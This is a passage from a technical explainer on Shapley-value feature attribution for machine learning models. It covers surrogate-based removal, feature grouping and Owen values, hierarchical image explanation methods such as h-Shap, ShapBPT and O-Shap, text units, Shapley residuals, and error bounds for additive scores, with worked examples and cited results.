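2. Draw a random coalition $S$ and replace the removed features with a marker value that never occurs in the data.
3. Adjust $g$ to reduce the squared error $\big(f(x)-g(x_S)\big)^2$.

The surrogate never receives the removed features, so it cannot reproduce $f(x)$ exactly. Many different inputs share the same kept values, and the surrogate must give one answer for all of them. Its expected error for that group is

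$$\mathbb{E}\big[(f(X)-g(x_S))^2\mid x_S\big]=\mathrm{Var}\big(f(X)\mid x_S\big)+\big(\mathbb{E}[f(X)\mid x_S]-g(x_S)\big)^2.$$

The variance does not depend on $g$, so the expected error is smallest when the second term is zero, which happens when $g(x_S)$ equals the conditional expectation. In the Gaussian example with $x_2=1$ kept, a value of 0.8 gives an expected error of 0.36, whereas the marginal value of 0 gives $0.36+0.64=1$.

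This argument assumes that the masks are random and independent of the input. If an algorithm tended to hide the most important pixels, the shape of the mask would carry information about the output. The result also assumes an ideal surrogate. A real one has limited capacity and training data, and may be inaccurate on coalitions that were rare in training.

Frye and colleagues compared the methods by their mean squared error in predicting the original model's output from randomly chosen coalitions.

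| Dataset | Marginal removal | Generative in-filling | Surrogate | Lowest possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drug survey | 0.0634 | 0.0536 | 0.0441 | 0.0436 |
| Abalone (shellfish measurements) | 0.0647 | 0.0293 | 0.0200 | unknown |
| Census | 0.0344 | 0.0300 | 0.0250 | unknown |
| Handwritten digits | 0.0448 | 0.0257 | 0.0121 | unknown |

All ten features in the drug survey were yes/no answers, so the researchers could calculate the lowest possible error. Each method's error above that minimum is the squared error in $v$ itself. Its square root is about 0.02 for the surrogate, 0.10 for in-filling and 0.14 for marginal removal, where the output is a probability. The surrogate is nearly exact here, though ten binary features make an easy test.

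For the other datasets, the amount of unavoidable error is unknown, so a low error does not prove that a surrogate is accurate. In-filling was still well short of ideal on the digits, where its error was more than twice the surrogate's. The surrogate also needed roughly a tenth as many model evaluations.

Each new model also needs its own surrogate, and the scores come from the surrogate rather than the network in use. These scores add up to $g(x)-g(\varnothing)$, which can differ slightly from the original network's output minus its average. However, the method runs the original network only on complete, real inputs, so missingness bias in that network cannot affect the scores.

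Later work has extended the surrogate approach. *Conditional Expectation Network for SHAP* (Richman and Wüthrich, 2023) uses a surrogate network to calculate conditional scores for neural networks and other regression models. *InstaSHAP* (Enouen and Liu, 2025) uses masking to train a model that is a sum of one-feature functions, so that the model produces conditional Shapley values in a single pass.

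Enouen and Liu explain how conditional removal can create an interaction that the model does not contain. In the Gaussian example, feature 1 alone is worth 1 and feature 2 alone is worth 0.8, but together they are worth only 1. The pair needs a correction of −0.8 for the information they share. The Shapley value splits this correction equally, so feature 1 receives 0.6 and feature 2 receives 0.4. The negative correction reflects redundancy in the data, since $f(x)=x_1$ has no interaction.

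### Generative flows and path methods

A recent negative result about generative models could seem to count against in-filling. In *Do Feature Attributions Need Generative Flows?*, Kavak and Wachinger (2026) examine versions of integrated gradients that replace the straight line from baseline to input with a curved path from a generative model. Across three image datasets and two classifiers, straightening the paths preserved or improved attribution quality. Straight lines from random Gaussian noise matched or outperformed the generative paths, and averaging over several noise baselines worked best overall.

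These experiments concern path methods only. A path from baseline to input generally changes all pixels gradually and together, whereas removal keeps some pixels unchanged and replaces the rest. Kavak and Wachinger did not test whether a generator can estimate the expected output given a set of kept pixels, so their results are not evidence against conditional removal.

One of their controls would also be useful for removal methods. They shuffled the generated baselines so that each image received a baseline made for a different image, and scores on a deletion test improved, so matching baselines to images had not been helping. The equivalent control for in-filling is to fill the gaps with content generated for unrelated images. If the estimates of $v(S)$ were no worse, the generator would not be using the kept pixels.

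## What counts as one feature: groups and hierarchies

Every removal rule needs a list of features to remove, and the same input allows many lists. A 224×224-pixel photograph can be divided into 50,176 pixels, 196 square patches or a handful of objects. The Shapley value treats each item on the list as one player, so splitting or merging items usually changes the scores, even when the model and the input stay the same.

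### A duplicated column

Kumar and colleagues demonstrate the problem with a column that repeats another one. Their argument is general, but a small case shows the size of the effect. Let A and B be independent fair bits, and let a model output 1 only if both equal 1. For the input $(1,1)$, conditional removal gives

$$v(\varnothing)=\tfrac14,\quad v(\{A\})=v(\{B\})=\tfrac12,\quad v(\{A,B\})=1.$$

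Each feature adds ¼ if it enters first and ½ if it enters second, so each scores ⅜.

Now add a column C that always equals B. Knowing C is as good as knowing B, so $v(\{C\})=v(\{B,C\})=\tfrac12$, and any coalition with A and at least one copy has value 1. A now enters first in only a third of the orders:

$$\phi_A=\tfrac13\cdot\tfrac14+\tfrac23\cdot\tfrac12=\tfrac5{12}.$$

B and C score ⅙ each, so the total credit for B's information falls from ⅜ to ⅓, even though the new column adds no information. As more copies are added, A's score approaches ½ and the combined score of B and its copies approaches ¼.

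The shift can also go the other way. If the model outputs 1 when either A or B equals 1, the two features each start with a score of ⅛. Adding C lowers A's score to 1/12 and raises the total for B and C to ⅙. So an analyst can't tell whether a duplicate has raised or lowered a score without knowing how the model combines the features.

Suppose B is a protected attribute and C is a harmless-looking column that matches it perfectly. Kumar and colleagues point out that two fairness audits of the same function would then give different numbers, depending on whether the auditor listed C as a feature.

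They suggest that asymmetric Shapley values, which add known causes before their effects, would solve this if C is an effect of B. In this example, that solves the problem only partly. C always enters after B and scores zero, but A still comes first in only one of the three permitted orders (ABC, BAC and BCA), so A keeps its 5/12 and B gets ⅓ instead of the original ⅜.

Marginal removal avoids the problem only if the model ignores the copy, and a trained network may well use both columns. If it outputs 1 only when A, B and C all equal 1, its predictions on real rows are unchanged, but the marginal scores are ⅓ for A and a total of 5/12 for B and C.

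### Scoring a group as one player

The obvious remedy is to treat B and C as a single player. In a group game, the features in each group enter or leave together, and the Shapley formula is applied to groups instead of single features. With the groups {A} and {B, C}, each group again scores ⅜, both under conditional removal and in the marginal example.

Adding up the individual scores of a group's members can give a different result from scoring the group as one feature. Suppose a model's output rises by 1 only when three particular features are all present, two from one group and one from another. The Shapley value splits that increase equally among the three features, so the first group's scores sum to ⅔. If each group is treated as one feature, the two groups split the increase equally and each gets ½.

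Chen, Chen and Ye (2024), in *Why Groups Matter*, apply this to credit scoring. Let $x_1$ be the number of payments overdue by less than three months, $x_2$ the number overdue by more than three months, and $x_3$ yearly income. The model is

$$f(x)=\sigma(-10+x_1+2x_2+x_3),\qquad \sigma(t)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}.$$

For the input $(0,40,20)$ and a baseline of zeros, feature 1 equals its baseline value, so it scores zero. Either of the other two features alone raises the output from nearly 0 to nearly 1, so each scores about ½. The scores of the two overdue counts therefore sum to about ½.

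A bank could just as well record the *total* number of overdue payments and the number overdue by more than three months. The same customer then has the input $(40,40,20)$, and the same model becomes $\sigma(-10+\tilde x_1+\tilde x_2+x_3)$. Any one of the three features is enough to bring the output close to 1, so each scores about ⅓, and the two overdue counts together score about ⅔. The group game gives the two counts as a group ½ under both codings.

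This happens because keeping the long-overdue count while removing the total creates a customer with 40 long-overdue payments but 0 overdue payments overall, which means −40 short delays in the original coding. The group game keeps or removes all features in a group together, so it never creates this combination.

The example is artificial, since a higher income raises the predicted risk and 40 overdue payments would be very unusual. But the same thing happens with ratios, which are common in finance. In a bankruptcy model, Chen, Chen and Ye replace retained earnings with retained earnings divided by total assets. The summed score of the two features falls from 0.66 to 0.50, even though the model's predictions stay the same.

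Summed scores can also move in the wrong direction. In another of their examples, two more late payments can only raise the predicted risk of default, but they lower the summed score of the late-payment features from 1.33 to 1.16. The group's own score stays at about 1.

Chen, Chen and Ye recommend grouping features that describe the same characteristic in the same unit and have no single natural coding. In a public credit dataset with ten features, they group three counts of late payments, one for each range of delay, because a lender could equally record them cumulatively. They would not group late payments with income. This is sensible advice for tables, where column definitions help show which features belong together. Grouping makes the scores independent of the coding inside each group, but they still depend on how the features are divided into groups, because splitting one group into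 two adds a player, as the duplicate column did.

### The Owen value

A group score does not show which member of the group mattered. The Owen value, which Guillermo Owen introduced in 1977, shares credit among the groups first and then within each group. Let there be $K$ groups $G_1,\dots,G_K$, let feature $i$ belong to $G_k$, and let $Q_T$ be the union of the groups in a set $T$. Then

$$\phi_i^{\mathrm{Ow}}=\sum_{T\subseteq\{1,\dots,K\}\setminus\{k\}}\ \sum_{S\subseteq G_k\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|T|!\,(K-|T|-1)!}{K!}\cdot\frac{|S|!\,(|G_k|-|S|-1)!}{|G_k|!}\,\big[v(Q_T\cup S\cup\{i\})-v(Q_T\cup S)\big].$$

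The first fraction is the probability that exactly the groups in $T$ enter before $G_k$. The second is the probability that exactly the features in $S$ enter before $i$ within the group. The Owen value therefore averages marginal contributions over only those orders in which each group's members enter consecutively. The members' scores add up to the group's score in the group game.

Take a model that outputs 1 if any of three features is present. Whichever feature enters first adds the full unit, so the Shapley value is ⅓ each. With the groups {1, 2} and {3}, the orders 1-3-2 and 2-3-1 drop out because feature 3 interrupts the group. Feature 3 comes first in two of the remaining four orders, so the Owen values are

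$$\left(\tfrac14,\ \tfrac14,\ \tfrac12\right).$$

Whether these scores are better depends on what the features are. If features 1 and 2 are the front and back of one goldfish and feature 3 is a second goldfish, giving each fish ½ is reasonable. If the features are three separate fish and two happen to swim close together, the lone fish looks twice as important as either of the others only because of the grouping.

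### Coalitions that a hierarchy never tests

Groups can contain smaller groups, which gives a tree with the whole input at the top. Such a hierarchy greatly reduces the number of coalitions. Rashid, Amparore and colleagues (2026), in *ShapBPT*, list them for a small tree with eight features:

$$\big\{\{\{1,2\},\{3,4\}\},\ \{\{5,6\},\{7\},\{8\}\}\big\}.$$

The Shapley value of feature 1 compares the output with and without that feature for all $2^7=128$ coalitions of the other seven. The Owen value for this tree needs only $2^3=8$ coalitions, because for feature 1 the tree groups the other features into three blocks, {2}, {3, 4} and {5, 6, 7, 8}, and each block is either entirely present or entirely absent.

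The tree therefore never tests features 1 and 7 together without feature 5. Suppose the model outputs 1 in that case and 0 otherwise.

| | Feature 1 | Feature 7 | Feature 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley value | 1/6 | 1/6 | −1/3 |
| Owen value for the tree | 0 | 1/4 | −1/4 |

Feature 1 gets the same Owen value as a feature that the model ignores. A hierarchy works well when distant branches affect the output only as wholes, but it can miss an effect that depends on a small part of another branch.

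Feature hierarchies are still hard to give up because they save so many model evaluations. Zhou, Xiao and Weng (2026), in *Owen-based Semantics and Hierarchy-Aware Explanation (O-Shap)*, consider 50 features, which have $2^{50}$ coalitions, or about $10^{15}$. They divide the features into two blocks, each block into five smaller ones, and each of those into five features, and put the number of evaluations at $2^{2+5+5}=4{,}096$. Counting every distinct coalition needed for at least one feature gives 9,724, which is still far fewer than $2^{50}$.

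For images, many methods use binary trees, in which every region splits into two. If region $T$ splits into $T_1$, which contains pixel $i$, and $T_2$, Rashid and colleagues write the Owen value recursively as

$$\Omega_i(Q,T)=\tfrac12\,\Omega_i(Q\cup T_2,\,T_1)+\tfrac12\,\Omega_i(Q,\,T_1),$$

where $Q$ contains everything already present outside $T$. The calculation considers $T_1$ once with its sibling and once without it. At a region that does not split further, the pixels share its marginal contribution equally:

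$$\Omega_i(Q,T)=\frac{v(Q\cup T)-v(Q)}{|T|}.$$

A balanced tree of depth $d$, with $n=2^d$ regions at the bottom, takes $2(4^d-1)/3$ model evaluations, or roughly $\tfrac23n^2$. That is far below $2^n$, but for 50,176 pixels it would still be about 1.7 billion. Software therefore limits the number of evaluations. It starts with the whole image and repeatedly splits the region with the largest score, using two evaluations per split, until it reaches the limit. A region whose positive and negative effects cancel may score close to zero and never be split.

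### Does the dummy axiom fail for images?

Zhou and colleagues also give a theoretical reason for using groups. They argue that the dummy axiom, which gives zero to any feature that never changes the value, is wrong for convolutional networks. If a filter responds to a region as a whole, they say, removing one pixel may change nothing because its neighbours sustain the response. The axiom would then give zero to every pixel in the region, even though the pixels matter together.

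That cannot happen. Let a region contain the pixels $g_1,\dots,g_m$, and add them to a coalition $Q$ one at a time. The total change is

$$v(Q\cup\{g_1,\dots,g_m\})-v(Q)=\sum_{j=1}^{m}\big[v(Q\cup\{g_1,\dots,g_j\})-v(Q\cup\{g_1,\dots,g_{j-1}\})\big].$$

If no pixel changes the value of any coalition, every term on the right is zero, so the whole region changes nothing either.

The argument by Zhou and colleagues covers only coalitions that include the neighbouring pixels, but the axiom applies only to a pixel that changes nothing in *any* coalition. Suppose a network recognises an object when at least half of its 1,000 pixels are visible. Removing any single pixel from the full image has no effect, so pixel-by-pixel occlusion gives every pixel a score of zero. The Shapley value gives each pixel 1/1,000, because each is sometimes the one that brings the visible pixels up to half. These scores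 are small enough that estimation error could easily hide them.

The Owen value violates the proposed replacement axiom that is supposed to justify it, though it satisfies the ordinary dummy axiom. The replacement axiom requires every feature in a group to score zero if the group as a whole never changes the output. Consider a group of two pixels with $v(\{1\})=1$ and $v(\varnothing)=v(\{2\})=v(\{1,2\})=0$. The group adds nothing, but the pixels' Owen values are ½ and −½. The good reasons for grouping pixels are that it reduces computation and makes attributions easier to read, and neither requires a new axiom.

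### Grids and superpixels

The simplest way to group pixels is a grid, which ignores the content of the image. Superpixel algorithms try to follow the content. One of the most common, SLIC (Simple Linear Iterative Clustering), places cluster centres on a regular grid with spacing $s$, assigns each pixel to the closest centre nearby, moves each centre to the average of its pixels, and repeats. Schallner, Rabold and colleagues (2019), in *Effect of Superpixel Aggregation on Explanations in LIME*, give its distance as

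$$D=\sqrt{d_c^2+\left(\frac{d_s}{s}\right)^2m^2},$$

where $d_c$ is the difference in colour, $d_s$ the distance in the image, and $m$ a setting that makes the superpixels more compact. Quickshift, LIME's default, links each pixel to a nearby point of higher density in colour and position. According to Schallner and colleagues, it offers no direct control over the number or size of the superpixels.

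One study tested several segmentation algorithms for LIME on a ResNet-50 that detects malaria in images of blood cells. For 85 infected cells that the network classified correctly, it compared LIME's top-scoring superpixel with the area a person had marked as relevant. The average Jaccard similarity was 0.52 for default Quickshift, 0.86 for the Felzenszwalb algorithm, 0.89 for a tuned Quickshift, 0.96 for SLIC and 0.98 for Compact-Watershed.

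The network was the same throughout, so the choice of superpixels clearly matters. But the researchers tuned every algorithm except default Quickshift to maximise this overlap. A high overlap therefore shows that a superpixel can fit a parasite's shape, but it is much weaker evidence that the network relied on that exact shape.

In *When Superpixels Fail on Documents*, Telnoff, Boros and colleagues (2026) studied scanned documents, where similar colour is a poor guide to structure. Their ResNet-50 sorted pages from the RVL-CDIP collection into 16 types. They explained its predictions for invoices, budgets and forms, comparing superpixels with grids and with the boxes that text-recognition (OCR) software draws around text.

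| Regions | Agreement between repeated runs | Fit of LIME's linear model ($R^2$) | Insertion (higher is better) | Deletion (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quickshift | 0.432 | 0.389 | 0.080 | 0.073 |
| SLIC | 0.792 | 0.218 | 0.374 | 0.089 |
| 4×4 grid | 0.975 | 0.508 | 0.589 | 0.126 |
| OCR text boxes | 0.933 | 0.557 | 0.764 | 0.031 |
| Text boxes plus 4×4 grid | 0.843 | 0.328 | 0.522 | 0.133 |
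| Text boxes plus 30×10 grid | 0.615 | 0.285 | 0.266 | 0.090 |

Telnoff and colleagues conclude that regions should follow the structure of the document, but the table supports this only in part. The most repeatable scores came from a plain 4×4 grid, which ignores document structure. It has only 16 regions, and LIME can estimate 16 coefficients from random masks more reliably than hundreds. Adding finer grids to the text boxes steadily lowered agreement between runs. The number of regions therefore probably explains much of the gain in stability.

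The text boxes did best on both the insertion and deletion tests. This is better evidence for them, although scores on these tests are also hard to compare when regions differ in size. LIME with text boxes also showed when the network relied on identification codes printed on the pages, a known shortcut in this dataset that LIME with superpixels often obscured.

### Three hierarchies for images

LIME uses a fixed set of superpixels, so if one covers half a dog and half a sofa, LIME cannot divide it. Hierarchical methods can subdivide regions with high scores. The SHAP software does this by repeatedly halving rectangles along their longer side, while h-Shap, ShapBPT and O-Shap use other trees of regions.

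**h-Shap** divides an image into quadrants and calculates their exact Shapley values, which takes $2^4=16$ model evaluations. It discards quadrants whose scores do not exceed a threshold and repeats the process on each of the others until it reaches a minimum size. The remaining regions all get the same final score. *Fast Hierarchical Games for Image Explanations* (Teneggi, Luster and Sulam, 2022) shows that finding $k$ relevant regions among $n$ takes at most $16k\log_4n$ evaluations. Finding one relevant pixel in an image of 1,024×1,024 pixels therefore takes at most 160 evaluations.

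h-Shap's main assumption is that the network outputs 1 exactly when at least one small region contains the thing it detects. A quadrant that scores zero then contains nothing relevant, so it is safe to discard. Under this assumption, h-Shap recovers the exact Shapley values, so three separate goldfish would score ⅓ each, however close together they are.

Teneggi and colleagues chose tasks that roughly fit this assumption:

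- finding crosses among other shapes in synthetic images
- finding one stage of the malaria parasite in 1,200×1,600-pixel blood smears
- finding green traffic lights in 960×1,280-pixel street scenes

The networks were more than 99% accurate on the first two tasks and about 95% accurate on the third. h-Shap located the relevant objects more accurately than the other Shapley-based methods and was 10 to 100 times as fast.

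The assumption fails when regions are smaller than the object. In one blood smear, the map deteriorated at 5×5 pixels because the network couldn't recognise a cell from such a small piece. An object that crosses the border between two quadrants causes a similar problem, since neither quadrant may contain enough of it for the network to recognise. Teneggi and colleagues suggest shifting the grid several times and averaging the results.

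**ShapBPT** builds its tree from the image before running the network. Every pixel starts as its own region, and the algorithm repeatedly merges the two adjacent regions with the smallest value of

$$\text{(colour range)}^2\times\text{area}\times\sqrt{\text{perimeter}},$$

calculated for the merged region, until only one region remains. It then applies the recursive Owen formula from the top down, splitting high-scoring regions first. The idea is that neighbouring pixels of similar colour probably have similar scores, so the splits should isolate an object sooner than a grid would.

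Rashid and colleagues tested ShapBPT on ImageNet photographs with a ResNet-50 and two vision transformers, and on object detection, facial attributes and defects in hazelnuts. Each experiment used 274 to 621 images. The regions ShapBPT highlighted generally overlapped better with the objects people had outlined than those from rectangular splitting did, and with only 100 model evaluations it outperformed most other methods. On the ResNet-50, rectangular splitting did slightly better than ShapBPT on the insertion test and worse on the deletion test. In a separate check on 100 images, ignoring colour when building the tree lowered the best overlap by 24%, while ignoring the perimeter lowered it by 4%.

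The overlap measure favours a tree whose regions follow visible edges, although Rashid and colleagues argue that it is fair because every method faces the same outlines. If a network recognised a dog by its face alone, a map of the whole dog would overlap better with the outline than a map of the face, but would describe the network less well. Their most informative control replaces the network with a formula whose output is the share of the object's pixels that are visible. Every pixel of the object then deserves equal credit, and ShapBPT came close to that answer with far fewer evaluations than rectangular splitting. This confirms that ShapBPT saves time when the relevant area is a whole object with visible edges.

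Twenty graduate students also ranked four maps for each of four images by how much each map helped them understand the prediction. ShapBPT came first in 51% of the rankings, the gradient-based method Grad-CAM in 33%, LIME in 10% and rectangular splitting in 6%. The difference between ShapBPT and rectangular splitting was clearly significant, but the differences from Grad-CAM and LIME were only marginally significant ($p=0.08$ and $0.09$). The students said they liked crisp maps with little noise, which is a preference about presentation.

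**O-Shap** uses the network to build the hierarchy. An edge detector first divides the image into segments. O-Shap then runs the network on each segment alone, with everything else set to a mean value, and merges adjacent segments whose outputs are similar. It repeats this until the whole image is one segment, then calculates Owen values for the resulting tree.

Zhou and colleagues want their trees to satisfy a consistency condition called the T-property: if the network recognises a dog in a small segment, it should also recognise one in any larger segment that contains it. They offer a proof that the trees satisfy this condition, but it assumes that the output for a merged segment is the average of the outputs for its parts, and there is no reason to expect this of a deep network.

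The merging rule can also fail when parts matter only in combination. If a network recognises a dog only when both the eyes and the snout are visible, either part alone may produce an output near zero, and so may a patch of sky. The rule then gives no basis for merging the eyes with the snout rather than the sky. Missingness bias could also easily affect which segments merge, because each segment appears alone on a blank background.

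The evaluation covered five image datasets and one tabular dataset. On ImageNet-S50, a set of photographs with outlined objects, O-Shap had an average overlap of 0.338 with the outlines, compared with 0.278 for SHAP and 0.225 for h-Shap. On a measure based on bounding boxes, SHAP did better, with 0.615 to O-Shap's 0.471. O-Shap took 2.5 seconds per image on a ResNet-50, SHAP 3.7 and h-Shap 0.5. These results are little guide to how h-Shap performs on its intended tasks, because recognising one of many object classes doesn't fit its assumption. O-Shap and ShapBPT weren't compared in either method's experiments, so there is no direct evidence on whether a tree should use the network's outputs or only the colours.

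### Tokens, words and sentences

Text has a ready-made hierarchy of tokens, words and sentences, but the choice of level still affects the scores. Suppose a review calls a film "superb" and "unmissable", and a classifier's tokeniser keeps the first word whole but splits the second into two tokens. If any one of the three tokens is enough for a positive label, each scores ⅓, so "unmissable" totals ⅔. With words as features, both words score ½. The extra credit for "unmissable" comes from the tokeniser, and a model with a different tokeniser could give "superb" the higher total instead.

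Words are therefore a better unit than tokens for comparing models, and sentences may be better still. In *Surrogate Fidelity*, Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues (2026) studied whether explanations of an open model also apply to a closed one. They gave eleven models from the Llama, Qwen, GPT and Gemini families yes/no questions about short passages from the BoolQ dataset. They removed one piece of the prompt at a time and recorded the change in the log-odds of the answer, which is the logarithm of the ratio of the probability of "yes" to that of "no".

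Across pairs of models, the squared correlation $r^2$ between the two models' sets of changes had a median of 0.451 for sentences and 0.168 for single words. The single-word figure is based on 10,000 word deletions per model. Agreement on the predictions themselves was about 0.72 in both cases. For sentences, shuffling the scores gave an $r^2$ of 0.175, and repeating the measurement on the same model gave at least 0.913, so the disagreement between models was mostly not random noise.

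For the open models, Chlenski and colleagues also measured how deletions changed the final internal representation. The models agreed fairly well on how far a deletion moved it, with a median $r^2$ of 0.84 for sentences and 0.54 for words. They agreed much less on how closely that movement lined up with the direction separating "yes" from "no", with a median $r^2$ of 0.20 for sentences and 0.02 for words.

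One explanation is that models rely on different words to reach the same answer. Another is that deleting a single word leaves broken grammar, and each model reacts to that differently. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations. It also measures only agreement between models, which could agree on a sentence's score even if the score misrepresented both of them. The result is a good reason not to transfer word scores from one model to another, but weaker evidence that sentence scores are more accurate for a single model.

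Scoring whole sentences also loses detail. If removing "The battery did not last a day" changes a prediction, the score doesn't show whether the network used "not". One could score the sentences first and then use the Owen value to divide each sentence's score among its words. While dividing one sentence's score, this method would keep or remove every other sentence whole, so it would miss cases where a word matters only alongside one particular word in another sentence.

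### Human concepts, the data or the model

Groups that match human concepts are the easiest to understand. *LIMEcraft* (2021) lets users outline regions, such as a skin lesion or a car, instead of accepting automatic superpixels. A dermatologist can use this to check whether the lesion as a whole mattered, but the outline won't show whether the network relied on the lesion's edge and a ruler lying next to it. Object outlines can also be generated automatically, but Rashid and colleagues note that the masks from Segment Anything, a widely used segmentation model, overlap and don't nest inside one another, so they can't be used directly in an Owen hierarchy.

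When features are copies or recodings of one another, the data are the best basis for grouping them. The duplicate column and the overdue payments need grouping however the model uses them, because treating their parts as separate players makes credit depend on how the data were recorded. Similar colour is a much weaker reason to group pixels. A white cat on snow would share superpixels with its background, even though a network may distinguish the two well.

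If the aim is to describe the network, the groups should ideally contain the features it uses together. But finding those groups requires much of the knowledge that the explanation is supposed to provide. O-Shap reduces the computation by testing isolated segments, but this misses combinations. Methods that learn groups from inside the network come closer to finding the features it uses together, but they depend on measuring interactions.

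For tables, the most defensible approach is to group columns by their definitions before calculating scores. Otherwise a developer could try several groupings and report the one in which a protected attribute looks least important. For images and text, an analyst can start with the units the user cares about, divide the high-scoring ones further, and repeat the analysis with a different division. If a lesion scores highly when a doctor outlines it but not when it is split into grid squares, the user should see both results.

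## Interactions that single scores cannot express

Grouping changes which parts of the input get a score, but each part still gets only one number. That is enough if every part adds a fixed amount to the output, whatever else is present. The value function $v$ is then additive:

$$v(S)=v(\varnothing)+\sum_{i\in S}\phi_i\quad\text{for every coalition }S.$$

The linearity axiom, sometimes called additivity, concerns adding two value functions, not two features. It does not require features to contribute independently. Shapley values satisfy it for every $v$, including those in which features depend heavily on one another.

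The table compares three models with two binary inputs, at the input $(1,1)$ with a zero baseline.

| Model | $v(\varnothing)$ | $v(\{1\})$ | $v(\{2\})$ | $v(\{1,2\})$ | Shapley values |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $x_1$ AND $x_2$ | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | (½, ½) |
| $x_1/2+x_2/2$ | 0 | ½ | ½ | 1 | (½, ½) |
| $x_1$ OR $x_2$ | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | (½, ½) |

The scores are identical, but removing one feature lowers the output to 0 for AND and to ½ for the average, and leaves it unchanged for OR. Suppose an output of 1 means a refused loan and the inputs are two bad marks on the applicant's record. Clearing one mark would reverse the AND model's decision but not the OR model's.

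### The case against the linearity axiom

Kumar and colleagues argue that the linearity axiom favours additive models. They cite a game-theory textbook by Osborne and Rubinstein, who describe the axiom as "not nearly so innocent as the other two", symmetry and dummy. Without linearity, other rules become possible, such as one that gives nothing to features that never change $v$ and divides the total equally among the rest. This rule is useless for a linear model, because a feature that contributes 100 gets the same score as one that contributes 1.

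They also argue that Shapley values are just as uninformative for models that multiply features. An example is $f(x)=x_1x_2\cdots x_d$, where the features are independent and all have mean 0. The expected output is 0 whenever any feature is missing, so the last feature added contributes the whole output. Averaged over all orders, each feature gets a score of $f(x)/d$. At the input $(10,\,0.1,\,1)$, the output is 1 and each feature gets ⅓.

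Whether that is a fault depends on what the scores are used for. Removing any of the three features brings the expected output to 0, so in that sense they are equally necessary. But adding 0.1 to the first feature raises the output only to 1.01, while adding 0.1 to the second doubles it. The criticism therefore applies mainly to using the scores to decide which input to change.

### Shapley residuals

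Kumar, Scheidegger and colleagues (2021), in *Shapley Residuals*, measure what the scores leave out. They place the coalitions at the corners of a cube with one dimension per feature. Each edge joins a coalition $S$ to $S\cup\{i\}$ and carries the marginal contribution of $i$ to $S$. The residual of feature $i$ takes three steps:

1. Form the vector $\nabla_iv$, which keeps the marginal contributions of feature $i$ and has zeros on all other edges.
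2. Find the value function $v_i$ whose own differences along the edges, $\nabla v_i$, come closest to $\nabla_iv$ in squared error.
3. Subtract to get the residual, $r_i=\nabla_iv-\nabla v_i$.

The difference $v_i(N)-v_i(\varnothing)$ is the Shapley value of feature $i$, so one calculation gives both the score and its residual. The residual is zero exactly when feature $i$ adds the same amount to every coalition.

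With two features, the length of either residual is half the absolute value of $v(\{1,2\})-v(\{1\})-v(\{2\})+v(\varnothing)$. This length is 0 for the average and ½ for both AND and OR, so the length alone can show that the features interact but not how.

A hypothetical admissions rule shows why a warning about interactions can matter. Let $g$ be −1 for men and 1 for women, and let $d$ be 1 or −1 for two departments. The rule admits an applicant if $g+d-2gd$ is positive. A woman who applies to department 1 gets an output of 0 and is rejected, while a man who applies there gets 2 and is admitted. If both features have mean 0 and are independent, the woman's Shapley values for gender and department are both 0. Her gender adds 1 to the output if it enters first and subtracts 1 if it enters second, which averages to 0.

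The same thing happened in a decision tree that predicts from light level and hour whether an office is occupied. For one input, the average prediction was 0.24. Fixing only the light level raised it to 0.40, fixing only the hour gave 0.25, and fixing both gave 0.01. Fixing the light level therefore adds 0.16 when the hour is not fixed and subtracts 0.24 when it is. The Shapley value of light is the average of these two effects, −0.04. Its residual has length 0.20, five times the size of the score, so a reader who sees only the score could easily conclude that light matters much less here than it does.

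Kumar and colleagues calculate residuals from all $2^d$ coalitions, which limits the method to about 20 or 30 features. They concede that practitioners may find residuals hard to interpret. With conditional removal, a large residual can come from correlated features rather than from the network.

### How large the error must be

You, Qu and colleagues (2025), in *Sum-of-Parts*, ask how closely single scores can match a function at all. They study self-attributing networks, which calculate their prediction as a sum of contributions $\alpha_i$, each belonging to a group of features $G_i$. For a target function $f^*$, the deletion error of a set $S$ is

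$$\Big|\,f^*(x)-f^*(x_{\bar S})-\sum_{i:\,S\cap G_i\neq\varnothing}\alpha_i\,\Big|,$$

where $x_{\bar S}$ is the input with the features in $S$ set to zero. A contribution counts as lost as soon as $S$ includes any member of its group. If every group is a single feature, the sum runs over the features in $S$. Insertion error compares $f^*(x_S)-f^*(0)$ with the contributions of groups that lie entirely inside $S$. Both totals add up the errors over all $2^d$ sets.

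Consider a product of $d$ binary features that all equal 1. Deleting any non-empty set changes the output from 1 to 0, so the scores in *every* non-empty set should sum to 1. With two features, each score should be 1 and so should their sum. The total error cannot be less than 1, because

$$|1-\alpha_1|+|1-\alpha_2|+|1-\alpha_1-\alpha_2|\ \ge\ (1-\alpha_1)+(1-\alpha_2)-(1-\alpha_1-\alpha_2)=1.$$

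Scores of (½, ½) reach this minimum.

For more features, it is enough to consider equal scores. The total error is a convex function of the scores and stays the same if we reorder the features. Averaging the best scores over all orderings makes them equal, and by convexity this cannot increase the error. With a common score $a$, the total is

$$E_d(a)=\sum_{k=1}^{d}\binom dk\,|1-ka|.$$

This function is piecewise linear, with breakpoints at $a=1,\tfrac12,\tfrac13,\dots,\tfrac1d$, so its minimum is at one of those points. The totals at these points are 5, 2 and 3 for three features, and 17, 5, 5 and 7 for four. The minimum is therefore 2 for three features and 5 for four, and it is 1 for two features. The Shapley values, ⅓ for three features and ¼ for four, give higher totals of 3 and 7 because they must sum to 1 to satisfy efficiency.

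You and colleagues find such minima with a linear program. Let $c_S$ be the true change for set $S$ and $\beta_S$ an upper limit on the error for that set:

$$\min_{\alpha,\beta}\sum_S\beta_S\quad\text{subject to}\quad \beta_S\ge c_S-\sum_{i\in S}\alpha_i,\quad \beta_S\ge\sum_{i\in S}\alpha_i-c_S.$$

Every linear program has a companion program called its dual, and here each feasible solution of the dual gives a lower bound on the error. The inequality for two features is one such bound. *Sum-of-Parts* proves that these bounds hold but not how fast they grow. It solves the program for 2 to 20 features, fits an exponential curve to the results, and conjectures that the growth continues.

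For the product, the formula for $E_d$ settles the matter. The slope changes sign at $a=1/\lceil d/2\rceil$, and the minimum is

$$\binom{d}{\lfloor d/2\rfloor}-1\ \ge\ \frac{2^d}{d+1}-1,$$

so the growth is exponential. However, the number of sets doubles with each feature too. At 20 features the minimum total is 184,755 over 1,048,576 sets, an average of 0.18 per set, compared with 0.25 for two features. Single scores describe the product badly at every size, but the average error does not explode.

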